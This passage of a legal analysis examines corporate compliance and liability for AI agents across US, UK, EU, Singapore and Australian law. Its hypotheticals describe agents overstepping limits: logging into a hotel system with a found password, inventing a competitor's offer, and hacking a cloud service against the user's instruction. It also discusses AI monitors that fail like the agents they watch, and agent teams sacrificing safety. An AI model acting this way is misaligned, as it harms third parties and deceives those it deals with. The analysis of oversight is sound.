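A victim may also cite the company's internal policies, which courts generally treat as evidence of what the company thought prudent, but not as the legal standard. A company that ignores its own strict policy can therefore fare worse before a jury than one that follows a modest policy.

### The Sentencing Guidelines

The best-known description of a compliance program in US law is section 8B2.1 of the Sentencing Guidelines, which federal judges consult when they sentence a company. The company must assess its risks periodically and, at a minimum:

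- set standards and procedures to prevent and detect crime
- have a board that understands and oversees the program, and give specific people daily responsibility for it, with enough resources, authority and access to the board
- make reasonable efforts to keep people with a history of misconduct out of positions of substantial authority
- train its staff
- monitor and audit for crime, and give employees a way to report it without fear of retaliation
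- back the program with incentives and discipline
- respond to any crime it finds and act to prevent another.

The drafters wrote the items for people, and some make little sense for software. For example, the threat of dismissal does not deter an AI agent. The item about people with a history of misconduct is easier to adapt, since a company can check how often a model cheats in published tests before letting it make payments.

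An effective program can reduce the fine. A judge multiplies a base fine by a range that depends on the company's culpability score. The score starts at 5, which gives a range of 1 to 2. An effective program subtracts 3 points, which lowers the range to 0.4 to 0.8. With a base fine of $1 million and no other adjustments, the company would face $400,000 to $800,000 instead of $1 million to $2 million. It loses the reduction if it unreasonably delays reporting the offense.

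Few cases about AI agents will reach sentencing, because most serious crimes require knowledge or intent. The Guidelines matter more for their influence on other areas of law. In Caremark, William Allen reasoned that directors who take their duties seriously would have to consider the Guidelines, so a Delaware judge would find this list familiar.

### The Justice Department's questions about AI

Since its September 2024 edition, the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* has included questions about AI for prosecutors to ask companies. Prosecutors consider what technology a company uses in its business and whether it has assessed the risks. Global Relay's *The DOJ revises Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs to spotlight new tech* describes further questions, such as whether the company tests and monitors the technology to confirm that it works as intended,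 and whether its general risk management covers AI. Prosecutors also ask how far humans are involved, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks* (2024). Blikshteyn, Newman and Issar's *AI and Corporate Compliance* (March 2026) still bases its advice to companies on the September 2024 edition.

On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for companies that develop, deploy or use AI, which the Trump administration now calls "Super Intelligence". Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the department's task force on the subject, named three precautions: limiting AI agents' authority, monitoring their effects in real time, and welcoming independent tests.

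*DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) summarizes a nine-page Justice Department memo that creates no new legal duties and does not require any particular technology, test or method of keeping records. Unplanned behavior by an AI system is not a crime in itself, and prosecutors will look for willful participation or willful blindness. They may give a company credit for a program that focuses on its main risks "even if it fails to prevent misconduct", especially if the company noticed the problem early enough to correct and report it.

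Companies should be ready to explain what their AI is authorized to do, how they track its risks, and how managers learn of incidents and respond. According to the memo, technical permissions and an instruction to "follow the law" are not enough to show that a compliance program is effective. That is sensible, because employers already tell their staff to obey the law, and prosecutors would not regard that instruction as a compliance program.

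Prosecutors will also consider whether a company can reliably reconstruct from its records what people instructed, decided and knew, and what the AI system did. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the memo mentions "zero data retention", under which the model's provider does not store the user's prompts or the model's outputs. A deployer may have a good reason for this, such as keeping customers' data confidential, but if it keeps no log of its own, it may be unable to show what happened.

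The memo is guidance for prosecutors and does not bind civil courts. A rival suing the travel seller could still cite it as evidence of what careful companies do. The seller would reply that the memo expressly requires no particular method. Both points are fair, and a jury could consider them.

### Frameworks from NIST and Singapore

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It groups a company's work under four headings: govern (give people responsibility), map (find out where the company uses AI and what could go wrong), measure (test for those problems) and manage (deal with them). The framework covers AI in general. In early 2026 NIST began separate work on standards for AI agents, including how an agent identifies itself and proves what it has permission to do.

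A voluntary framework can acquire legal force if a legislature refers to it. Texas's 2025 AI statute gives a defense to a company that finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognized framework. The defense covers claims under that statute but not negligence suits.

*Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, in The Regulatory Review, describes Senator Mark Warner's proposed federal law for AI agents that serve consumers. An agent would need documented permission from its user. That permission would be limited in scope, and the user could withdraw it. The agent's actions would have to be recorded, and NIST would identify technical standards for how agents deal with online platforms.

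Singapore released its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on January 22, 2026. Raji and Bashir knew of no other government framework written specifically for AI agents. Singapore's framework advises companies to assess and limit the risks before deployment, make particular humans accountable, use technical controls, and help users act responsibly. It is voluntary even in Singapore. An expert witness in a US case could cite it to show that a precaution was known and practical by early 2026, but failing to follow it would not by itself prove negligence.

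### The likely components

These sources were written for different purposes, but they overlap enough to suggest what a court would look for. The monitoring required would depend on the risk. For example, a bakery that uses an AI agent to draft emails would need very little.

A company should start with an inventory of its AI agents, because it cannot limit or watch an agent it does not know it has. For each agent, the inventory should give the task, the underlying model, the systems the agent can reach and the employee responsible. Without an inventory, a marketing department could give an agent access to customer records, and the compliance team might first learn of it from a complaint.

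Limited permissions are probably the most valuable precaution, because they work before any harm occurs and don't rely on the AI agent following instructions. The travel seller's agent may sign a contract above $50,000 even if told not to, but if the signing software rejects any contract above that amount, the agent cannot complete the $70,000 hotel deal in act (b).

A company can require a person's approval for acts that are too useful to forbid but too risky to leave to software, such as those that are hard to reverse, commit a large sum or affect another company's systems. The list of these acts has to be short enough for that person to read each request properly.

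Logs let the company find out what happened and prove it. The December memo and Andrew Ferguson's remark about audit trails both suggest that investigators will ask for them. A useful log links each action to the instruction behind it, the permission that allowed it and the employee responsible for the AI agent. Without these links, the company may know which file the agent opened but not who gave it access.

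The company should test the AI agent before deployment and again whenever the model, the instructions or the permissions change. A test from January is weak evidence about an AI agent whose developer replaced the underlying model in June. The company should also test AI agents together if they will work together.

An escalation rule determines which problems go to senior managers and the board, and how quickly. For example, the travel seller could require staff to report any unauthorized login to the general counsel within a day and to a board committee at its next meeting. Without such a rule, warnings may stop at the compliance team, as the three warnings in fact (d) did.

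How much the board needs to hear depends on the business. The Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* lists four settings in which AI could lead to an oversight claim: AI is the company's main business, AI is central to the company's operations, AI supports a high-risk activity, or routine use of AI causes foreseeable harm. The last is too broad, because foreseeable harm points to negligence, and an oversight claim requires bad faith.

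Someone must also have the power to stop the AI agent at any hour without first getting the sales department to agree. A shutdown can be expensive if the business depends on the agent, so the company needs another way to do the work. The travel seller could train ten employees to issue refunds by hand for a few days. The person on duty also needs to know what justifies a shutdown, as OpenAI's response to the June alert shows.

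Finally, the company should record who looked at each serious problem, what they concluded and what they changed. Such records helped Boeing's directors in the second case against them. They can also hurt a company, because unanswered warnings are strong evidence for the other side. But without records, a company will struggle to show that anybody responded.

### What a random sample misses

Many companies check work by reading a random sample. This works well for finding common errors, but unlawful acts by an AI agent may be rare. Suppose the travel seller's AI agent takes 240,000 actions a year, of which 24 are unlawful, and employees review a random 2%, or 4,800 actions.

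Each unlawful action has a 98% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all 24 are left out is about 0.98^24, or 62%, so the reviewers have only about a 38% chance of seeing any of them. Their chance could be far lower if they sampled whole tasks to understand the context. If all 24 actions belonged to a single task, a 2% sample of tasks would have a 2% chance of including it.

A sample with no violations is weak evidence that the AI agent is obeying the law. If 150 actions a year were unlawful, the chance that the sample would miss all of them would be 0.98^150, or about 5%. After finding no violations in 4,800 actions, the seller can say with 95% confidence only that there are no more than about 150 unlawful actions a year, which is six times the true number.

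Employees would have to review about 28,000 actions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 24. At two minutes each, that would take about 940 hours a year, compared with 160 hours for the 2% sample.

The seller can find many more unlawful actions by choosing which ones to review. Suppose 4,000 of the year's actions involve a password, a contract or an exception to the refund policy, and 20 of the 24 unlawful actions are among them. If employees read all 4,000 and use the remaining 800 reviews for a random sample of everything else, they will see at least 20 unlawful actions. If they chose all 4,800 reviews at random, they would see an average of 0.48.

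Targeted review depends on reviewers recognizing unlawful actions. If they recognize only half, they will catch about 10 of the 20. Targeted review also reveals little about actions that nobody considered risky. Even if the 800 random reviews found no violations, there could still be about 880 among the other 236,000 actions. The company should update its list of risky actions whenever a complaint or a test reveals a new one.

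These figures affect what a victim can prove. If the rival argues that the seller should have read a random 2% of the log, the seller can answer that this would probably have found nothing, so the claim would fail on causation. A better argument is that someone should have checked every login to an outside system within a day. That check would have come too late for the first login but could have prevented the rest.

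They also matter for what managers tell the board. "We reviewed 4,800 actions and found no violations" may be true, but a director could reasonably take it to mean that the AI agent is obeying the law. Candid managers would add that the result is consistent with as many as 150 violations a year.

### Kolt's objection

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that monitoring methods designed for people can work for AI agents. Monitoring people is already imperfect, because it costs money and employers often hire experts for knowledge they lack themselves. A client, for example, may be unable to tell whether an investment adviser's decision was sound at the time.

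AI agents make each of these problems worse. They can work much faster than people and in much greater numbers, so monitoring them costs more. They may take on work that is hard to judge, such as running an online shop, and may do things no supervisor thought to look for. Kolt also cites an argument by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price that it is circular to rely on humans to check a system that a company bought because it outperforms humans. If people have to check everything, the company loses most of the benefit of the software.

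One response is to have other AI systems monitor the agents. Suppose a monitoring system flags 95% of unlawful actions and 1% of lawful ones. Over the seller's 240,000 actions, it would flag about 23 of the 24 unlawful actions and 2,400 lawful ones. Only about one flag in a hundred would be correct, but employees could review every flagged action in about 80 hours, half the time they would need for the 2% sample, and would see nearly every violation.

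Kolt considers this approach promising but potentially dangerous. An AI monitor can fail in the same ways as the agent it watches, and a company that trusts it may stop doing its own checks. The 95% in the example is an assumption, which the seller would have to test by planting violations. A company could reduce the danger by testing the monitor regularly and keeping some human review that does not depend on the monitor's flags.

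Another response is to rely less on monitoring and more on prevention. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl argue, in an article summarized by The Regulatory Review, that the technical systems around an AI agent may already constrain it more strongly than the law constrains a human. They also want developers to build agents that explain a plan before carrying it out, so that a user can catch mistakes first. Technical constraints handle the problem of scale well, because a blocked permission stops the 240,000th attempt as easily as the first. Explaining plans helps less, because someone still has to read them.

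Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues would go further and design AI agents for high-stakes work to refuse illegal actions even when breaking the law would help the company. If this worked reliably, there would be far fewer violations to find. The deployer would still have to check that the agents refuse.

Kolt acknowledges that software is easier to observe than people in some ways. A company can automatically record every action an AI agent takes, and researchers can run experiments on the agent that they could not run on an employee. Kolt therefore supports logs, real-time monitoring, and identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved, but mainly warns that monitoring only reveals problems, and somebody then has to act on them.

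Kolt's objection is strongest against a company that has one employee reading logs and calls this human oversight. It is weaker against a system in which permissions block most dangerous acts, software sorts the rest and people examine a few hundred or a few thousand cases. For a negligence claim, it also matters that the company chose how fast to run its AI agent. If the seller cannot supervise 240,000 actions a year, a jury may ask why it did not start with 20,000.

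### Naming a safety lead

An experiment with teams of AI agents suggests that it matters who is responsible for safety. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to a single AI agent and to teams of nine, each with a project manager and eight programmers. All the agents ran on Anthropic's models. In one task, they had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no program could meet both goals.

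The teams generally sacrificed more safety than the single AI agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. With two weaker models, the difference was 5 points or less. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference of the five models, at 3 points. A company therefore cannot use a test of a team on one kind of work to predict how the same team will behave on another.

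Much of the difference in the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. AI agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it once they noticed. Those three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between the two.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies. In the sepsis task, having the AI agents review one another's work was not enough, nor was telling each one that it was personally responsible for safety or requiring them to report concerns to the project manager. A group chat helped only partly. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one AI agent responsible for the whole system, with authority to change any part of it. The lead alone helped with some models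 but gave uneven results with others.

The combination was also the most reliable in the news task, although it closed only about half of the gap for one model. Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference there. In a third set of tests, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with unethical requests such as evading sanctions. Only one model had a clear gap, and with that model, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command raised the team's ethics score above a single AI agent's.

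These results are useful but do not prove that a safety lead prevents lawbreaking. The tests mostly measured how AI agents balance safety against cost, and all the models came from one developer. The lead was also software, which cannot answer to a court or a board, so a company would still need a human who is responsible for the team.

Even so, the remedy resembles section 8B2.1's long-standing requirement that a specific person have day-to-day responsibility and enough authority to act. The failed remedies resemble common corporate arrangements, such as a policy that safety is everyone's job or a rule that staff should tell their manager. A plaintiff could use the experiment to argue that a company running a team of AI agents should have made one of them, and one employee, responsible for the result. The company would have difficulty explaining why it hadn't taken this precaution, since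 it costs very little.

### A program for the travel seller

Suppose that before the rival's complaint, the travel seller had restricted its AI agent's access to passwords, built the $50,000 limit into the signing software, and put one compliance officer in charge of the agent. The officer reads every flagged login and contract, can switch the agent off, and reports to a board committee each quarter. The agent still finds a password that a hotel pasted into an email and uses it to log in to the hotel's booking system.

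The hotel would struggle to prove negligence unless it could name a further precaution that was worth its cost, such as software that removes passwords from incoming email. A shareholder would have almost no case against the directors. Prosecutors would have little reason to pursue the seller if the officer found the login the next day, told the hotel and closed the gap.

The result could be quite different if the officer had already received two warnings about passwords in emails. The officer's response to them would then matter more than how good the program looked on paper. A note showing that the officer checked the log after the first warning and asked for a filter would help the seller, even if the filter was late. If the officer had written only "no action needed", the hotel's lawyer would ask the officer to explain why.

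## How other legal systems treat the same conduct

The travel seller deals with hotels and customers in many countries, so foreign law may govern some of what its AI agent does. According to Solicitors Journal, AI agents have no legal personality, and common law courts look to the people and companies behind the software. That basic point would hold almost everywhere. Legal systems differ more on what a victim has to prove, which losses count, and whether a careless director has breached a duty.

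### The UK legal statement

On July 7, 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of judges, lawyers and academics, published a legal statement titled *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The statement covers only private law and only harm that nobody caused deliberately. The taskforce concluded that contract, negligence and product liability law can handle most cases without a special regime for AI.

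The statement does not bind any court, but English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*. A judge hearing the first English case about an AI agent would therefore probably read this statement closely.

Under both the taskforce's analysis and the US Restatement, a company can be vicariously liable for an employee who uses an AI agent carelessly, but not for the AI agent itself.

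Some duties, known as non-delegable duties, remain with a company whoever does the work. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability: UKJT publishes its final statement* (2026) gives two examples: an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. If a hospital's AI agent orders the wrong dose, the hospital is likely to be liable even if it chose and supervised the agent carefully. US courts also recognize non-delegable duties, so an American patient could try the same argument. The argument would not help the rival in act (c), because the travel seller owed the rival no such duty.

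The taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm that an AI system causes autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* takes this to mean that the more a system can do without human involvement, the more likely its developer is to be liable.

It is safer to read the taskforce's conclusion narrowly, as a point about causation. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) discusses it under that heading, alongside a comparison with knives. A knife manufacturer is generally not liable for a stabbing, because the criminal's independent decision breaks the causal link between the manufacturer and the injury. An AI system's own decision usually would not break the causal link. On this reading, the taskforce's reasoning leads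 to roughly the rule that California enacted in AB 316, and the victim must still prove a duty of care and a breach. It also fits the taskforce's view that, without fault, the loss generally stays with the victim. English negligence law seldom compensates purely financial loss, so the rival would struggle to recover its loss in London as well.

English law may be more helpful to the injured party when several companies are at fault. Suppose three companies carelessly let their AI agents flood a hotel's booking server with requests, and any two of the agents would have been enough to crash it. Each company can say that the crash would have happened without its agent. Under the principle of material contribution, the hotel may have to show only that each company's carelessness contributed to the damage. According to Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce saw no reason in principle why courts could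 not apply this principle to AI.

English law also differs on false statements. If the travel seller's AI agent got a hotel to cut its price by inventing a competitor's offer, the hotel's claim for deceit would fail unless a human intended the lie or was reckless about it. But under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a party that made a false statement to obtain a contract owes damages unless it proves it reasonably believed the statement. The seller could hardly prove that, since nobody there had any belief about the offer. The hotel would first have to show that the statement was the seller's. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that no English court has decided whether an AI system can make a statement "on behalf" of a legal person, although a company that presents a chatbot as speaking for it may be liable.

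### Failing to prevent fraud

Convicting a company was traditionally much harder under English criminal law than under US law. English prosecutors generally had to show that someone senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind and will" had the guilty state of mind. The hotel employee whose threats led to Hilton's antitrust conviction would not have been senior enough.

Parliament has created several offenses that avoid this problem. Since September 1, 2025, the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* has made a large organization guilty of an offense if a person associated with it commits fraud intending to benefit the organization or its clients. An organization is large if it meets at least two of these conditions: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million, and more than 250 employees. Prosecutors do not have to show that any manager knew about the fraud.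 WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) adds that the offense can apply to foreign companies if the fraud happens in the UK or affects customers there.

An "associated person" may be an employee, a legal agent, a subsidiary, or anyone else who performs services for the organization or on its behalf. A court must consider all the circumstances, not just the formal relationship. The Act requires a person, however, so an AI agent does not qualify merely because it performs services. Thomson Snell & Passmore's *AI and agency law* explains that only humans and entities with legal personality can be legal agents under UK law.

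An AI agent is almost certainly not an associated person. Even if a court stretched the definition to include one, there would still have to be a fraud, and fraud by false representation requires dishonesty and knowledge that the statement is, or might be, untrue. The invented hotel offer would therefore not make the seller guilty if no human knew about it.

The developer is a person, but not always an associated person. Government guidance distinguishes people who provide services to a company, such as outside accountants, from those who act on its behalf. A developer that only licenses software looks more like the accountant, while one that runs the AI agent and negotiates with hotels for the seller is closer to a legal agent.

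The greatest risk comes from employees who approve an AI system's work. In WilmerHale's example, a finance director approves an AI-drafted announcement that a project has become a profitable contract, although nobody has signed the contract. The director expects the deal to close and plans to blame the software if anyone objects. The director only needs to have known that the statement might be misleading, so training on AI errors could help prove the fraud. That training would also help the company show that it had tried to prevent the fraud.

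Unlike in the US, the company has a complete defense if it proves that its procedures to prevent fraud were reasonable, or that it was reasonable to have none. WilmerHale recommends that companies record where they use AI, make a senior manager accountable for the riskier uses, check statements against their sources before release, and keep prompts and approvals.

Under a newer rule, in force since June 29, 2026, a company can be guilty of any offense that a senior manager commits while acting within their actual or apparent authority, according to CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The earlier version covered only economic crimes. McDermott (2026) points out that reasonable procedures do not excuse the company under the newer rule.

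Suppose the rival in act (c) is British, and someone at the travel seller reads the log and then tells the AI agent to keep logging in. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires knowledge that the access is unauthorized, which that person now has. The seller can be guilty too if the person is a senior manager, but probably not if the person is a junior analyst. A US court could attribute even the junior analyst's knowledge to the company.

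### The European Union's product rules

The EU has gone further than the UK in holding developers liable without proof of fault. Its revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software and AI systems as products, whether or not they are part of a physical object. It covers products that companies put on the EU market after December 9, 2026. In the UK, strict product liability applies to AI mainly when it is built into a physical product. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) mentions a coming review of those rules that will consider AI.

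Only individuals can claim under the directive. They can recover for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of data they do not use professionally. If an AI agent deletes a customer's family photos, the customer may have a claim. The directive does not cover a customer who only loses a promised refund, or a company in Hugging Face's position.

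The victim must prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the defendant to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the defendant refuses. Disclosure matters for AI agents because the company usually holds the logs. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can also presume it once the victim shows that it is likely.

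Strict liability falls on the manufacturer, which will usually be the developer. But a deployer also counts as a manufacturer if it develops an AI agent for its own use, puts its own name on someone else's, or substantially modifies one. A travel company that builds its own AI agent may therefore face strict liability that it would have avoided by licensing an existing product.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped a wider range of victims. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Liability Directive Executive Summary*, it would have covered fault-based claims over the output of AI systems of every risk level. Victims would still have had to prove fault, but courts could sometimes have presumed that the fault caused the output.

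Without it, a business that an AI agent harms has to rely on national law, which varies widely. German negligence law protects listed interests such as health and property, but generally doesn't cover purely financial loss. The publishers who won against Google in Munich had suffered harm to their reputation, which German law protects. French law compensates financial loss more readily. It also makes the custodian of a thing liable for damage the thing causes, without proof of fault, though it is unclear whether software counts as a thing. The rival in act (c) would therefore probably prefer to sue in France.

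### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies before any harm occurs. Deployers of high-risk AI systems must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must monitor the system, report serious incidents, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. They must keep any system logs they control for at least six months.

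These duties resemble the monitoring that a US court might consider reasonable, but an EU regulator could fine a company for neglecting them even if no harm followed. The EU has postponed the duties until December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Whether an AI agent is high-risk depends on what it is used for, not on whether it acts on its own. Software that ranks job applicants qualifies, while the travel seller's refund agent probably does not. The high-risk rules can therefore miss an agent that has an ordinary job but could use its access to passwords to break into another company.

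The Act addresses some of that danger by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage systemic and cybersecurity risks. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Solicitors Journal. It is less clear how far these rules cover an internal test of a model that is not yet on the EU market.

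### Singapore's open questions

IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) is a discussion paper from Singapore's media and technology regulator, which had already published a voluntary governance framework for AI agents. More than 20 people from government, universities, law firms and companies contributed, including employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta. The paper covers private law and makes no policy recommendations.

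The group tested the law on a hypothetical case. Alice tells her AI agent to check with her before any high-impact step, then asks it to sign her up for a popular class at midnight. Her details are in a document on a cloud service that is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks the service. Its reasoning text shows that it would normally have asked her first, but it expected her to be asleep and the class to fill up. The intrusion causes more downtime and exposes other customers' data, and some of them lose money to identity thieves.

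Everyone involved may have been careful, since Alice gave a sensible instruction, the browser tool worked as intended, and the cloud service had standard security. Even if the company that sold the AI agent was careless, it may not have had a close enough relationship with the cloud service to owe it a duty of care. Singapore's courts use one test for this duty whatever kind of loss the victim suffers, so purely financial loss is less of an obstacle there than in England or the US. The test still requires a close relationship, and some members worried about creating a duty to the whole world.

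The group also disagreed about foreseeability. Some members thought companies can foresee surprises because everyone knows AI agents produce them. If that were enough, foreseeability would barely limit a company's liability for what its AI agent did. The paper acknowledges this difficulty, since a court would still need to identify a particular type of harm.

Strict liability was the main alternative. Victims could claim against any of several companies, which would then split the cost, or one designated company could pay first. Critics objected that this would treat careful and careless companies alike. Supporters replied that careful companies also chose to release software they knew was unpredictable. If one company paid first, a victim of identity theft would not have to find out whether the model, the browser tool or Alice's prompt was to blame. Capping damages, or limiting claims to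 victims closely connected with the AI agent, could keep the cost manageable.

A majority thought that existing law could handle many cases, but doubted that the programmer's knowledge, the test in Quoine v. B2C2, would work for AI agents. The group left three questions for further study:

- How should responsibility be divided among the developer, the deployer and the other companies involved?
- How can the law help consumers and others with little bargaining power, perhaps through cheaper tribunals or presumptions of fault?
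- Who should bear the loss when everyone took care and the AI agent still did something unforeseeable?

Negligence law already leaves that last loss with the victim, so the group asked whether this remains acceptable as AI agents become more common.

### Careless directors outside Delaware

UK and Australian law is considerably stricter with directors. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires them to use reasonable care, skill and diligence. It sets a minimum standard for every director and a higher one for those with special expertise, so a former software engineer on the travel seller's board might have to ask better questions about an AI agent than a former hotel manager. Australia's Corporations Act 2001 also requires reasonable care and diligence.

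| | Delaware | UK | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault needed for failed oversight | Bad faith | Carelessness | Carelessness |
| Can the company's charter excuse careless directors from damages? | Yes | No | No |
| Who typically sues | A shareholder, for the company | The company, its liquidator, or the government seeking a ban | The corporate regulator |
| Possible result | Damages | Damages or a ban from running companies | A fine, a ban or damages |

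English courts considered directors' duty to supervise after the collapse of Barings, a London bank. In 1995 Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost £827 million in unauthorized trades. Leeson also controlled the office that recorded the trades, and an internal audit had warned about that arrangement the year before. The court banned three former Barings directors from running companies for incompetence, without finding them dishonest. The judge held that directors may delegate work but must still supervise it and know enough about the business to do so. A board would repeat Barings' mistake if it let an AI agent write the only record of its own actions.

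In ASIC v Vocation (2019), Australia's Federal Court held that a company's chairman had breached the duty of care by not making proper inquiries about a compliance problem. The regulator did not have to prove bad faith. Vocation ran training colleges that depended on government money. In 2014 the state of Victoria withheld payments while it examined whether two of the company's subsidiaries were meeting their funding contracts. Vocation did not tell investors how serious this was, and it collapsed the next year. The chairman had to pay A$25,000 and could not manage a company for two years.

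In Delaware, an oversight claim against the same chairman would probably fail. He knew about the state's review, but the Walgreens case showed that an official investigation does not prove directors knew of a violation. A typical charter would also excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness such as trusting managers too readily. No Delaware regulator could have sought the fine or the ban. The chairman might still have faced a claim under federal securities law because Vocation misled investors, but that law would not cover a board that missed warnings about an AI agent and told investors nothing false.

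When an Australian company breaks the law, courts decide whether its directors are also liable by weighing the foreseeable harm to the company against the benefits of the conduct and the burden of preventing it, much as US courts do in negligence cases. In Cassimatis v ASIC (2020), an appeals court upheld a ruling against two directors of Storm Financial, which had advised clients to borrow against their homes and invest in shares. Storm gave much the same advice to clients who were near retirement and had few assets, for whom it was plainly unsuitable. The directors should have foreseen that this would break the law and could ruin the company.

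That reasoning would suit an AI agent well because it may also apply one flawed method to thousands of customers. If tests showed that the agent misled 1% of them, an Australian court could ask whether a careful director would have paid for a fix, while a Delaware court would ask whether the directors knew they were failing in their duty.

The three warnings in fact (d) would therefore expose directors to a greater risk of liability under UK or Australian law. They could not defend themselves just by proving that the warnings never reached them, because a court could ask why they had no reliable way of hearing about such problems. They might still win if the board had set up a sensible reporting system and the compliance team had failed to follow it.

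Because the travel seller is a Delaware corporation, Delaware law would still protect its directors even if all the harm happened in Sydney. If the seller ran its Australian business through a local subsidiary, the subsidiary's directors would owe that subsidiary Australia's stricter duty of care.
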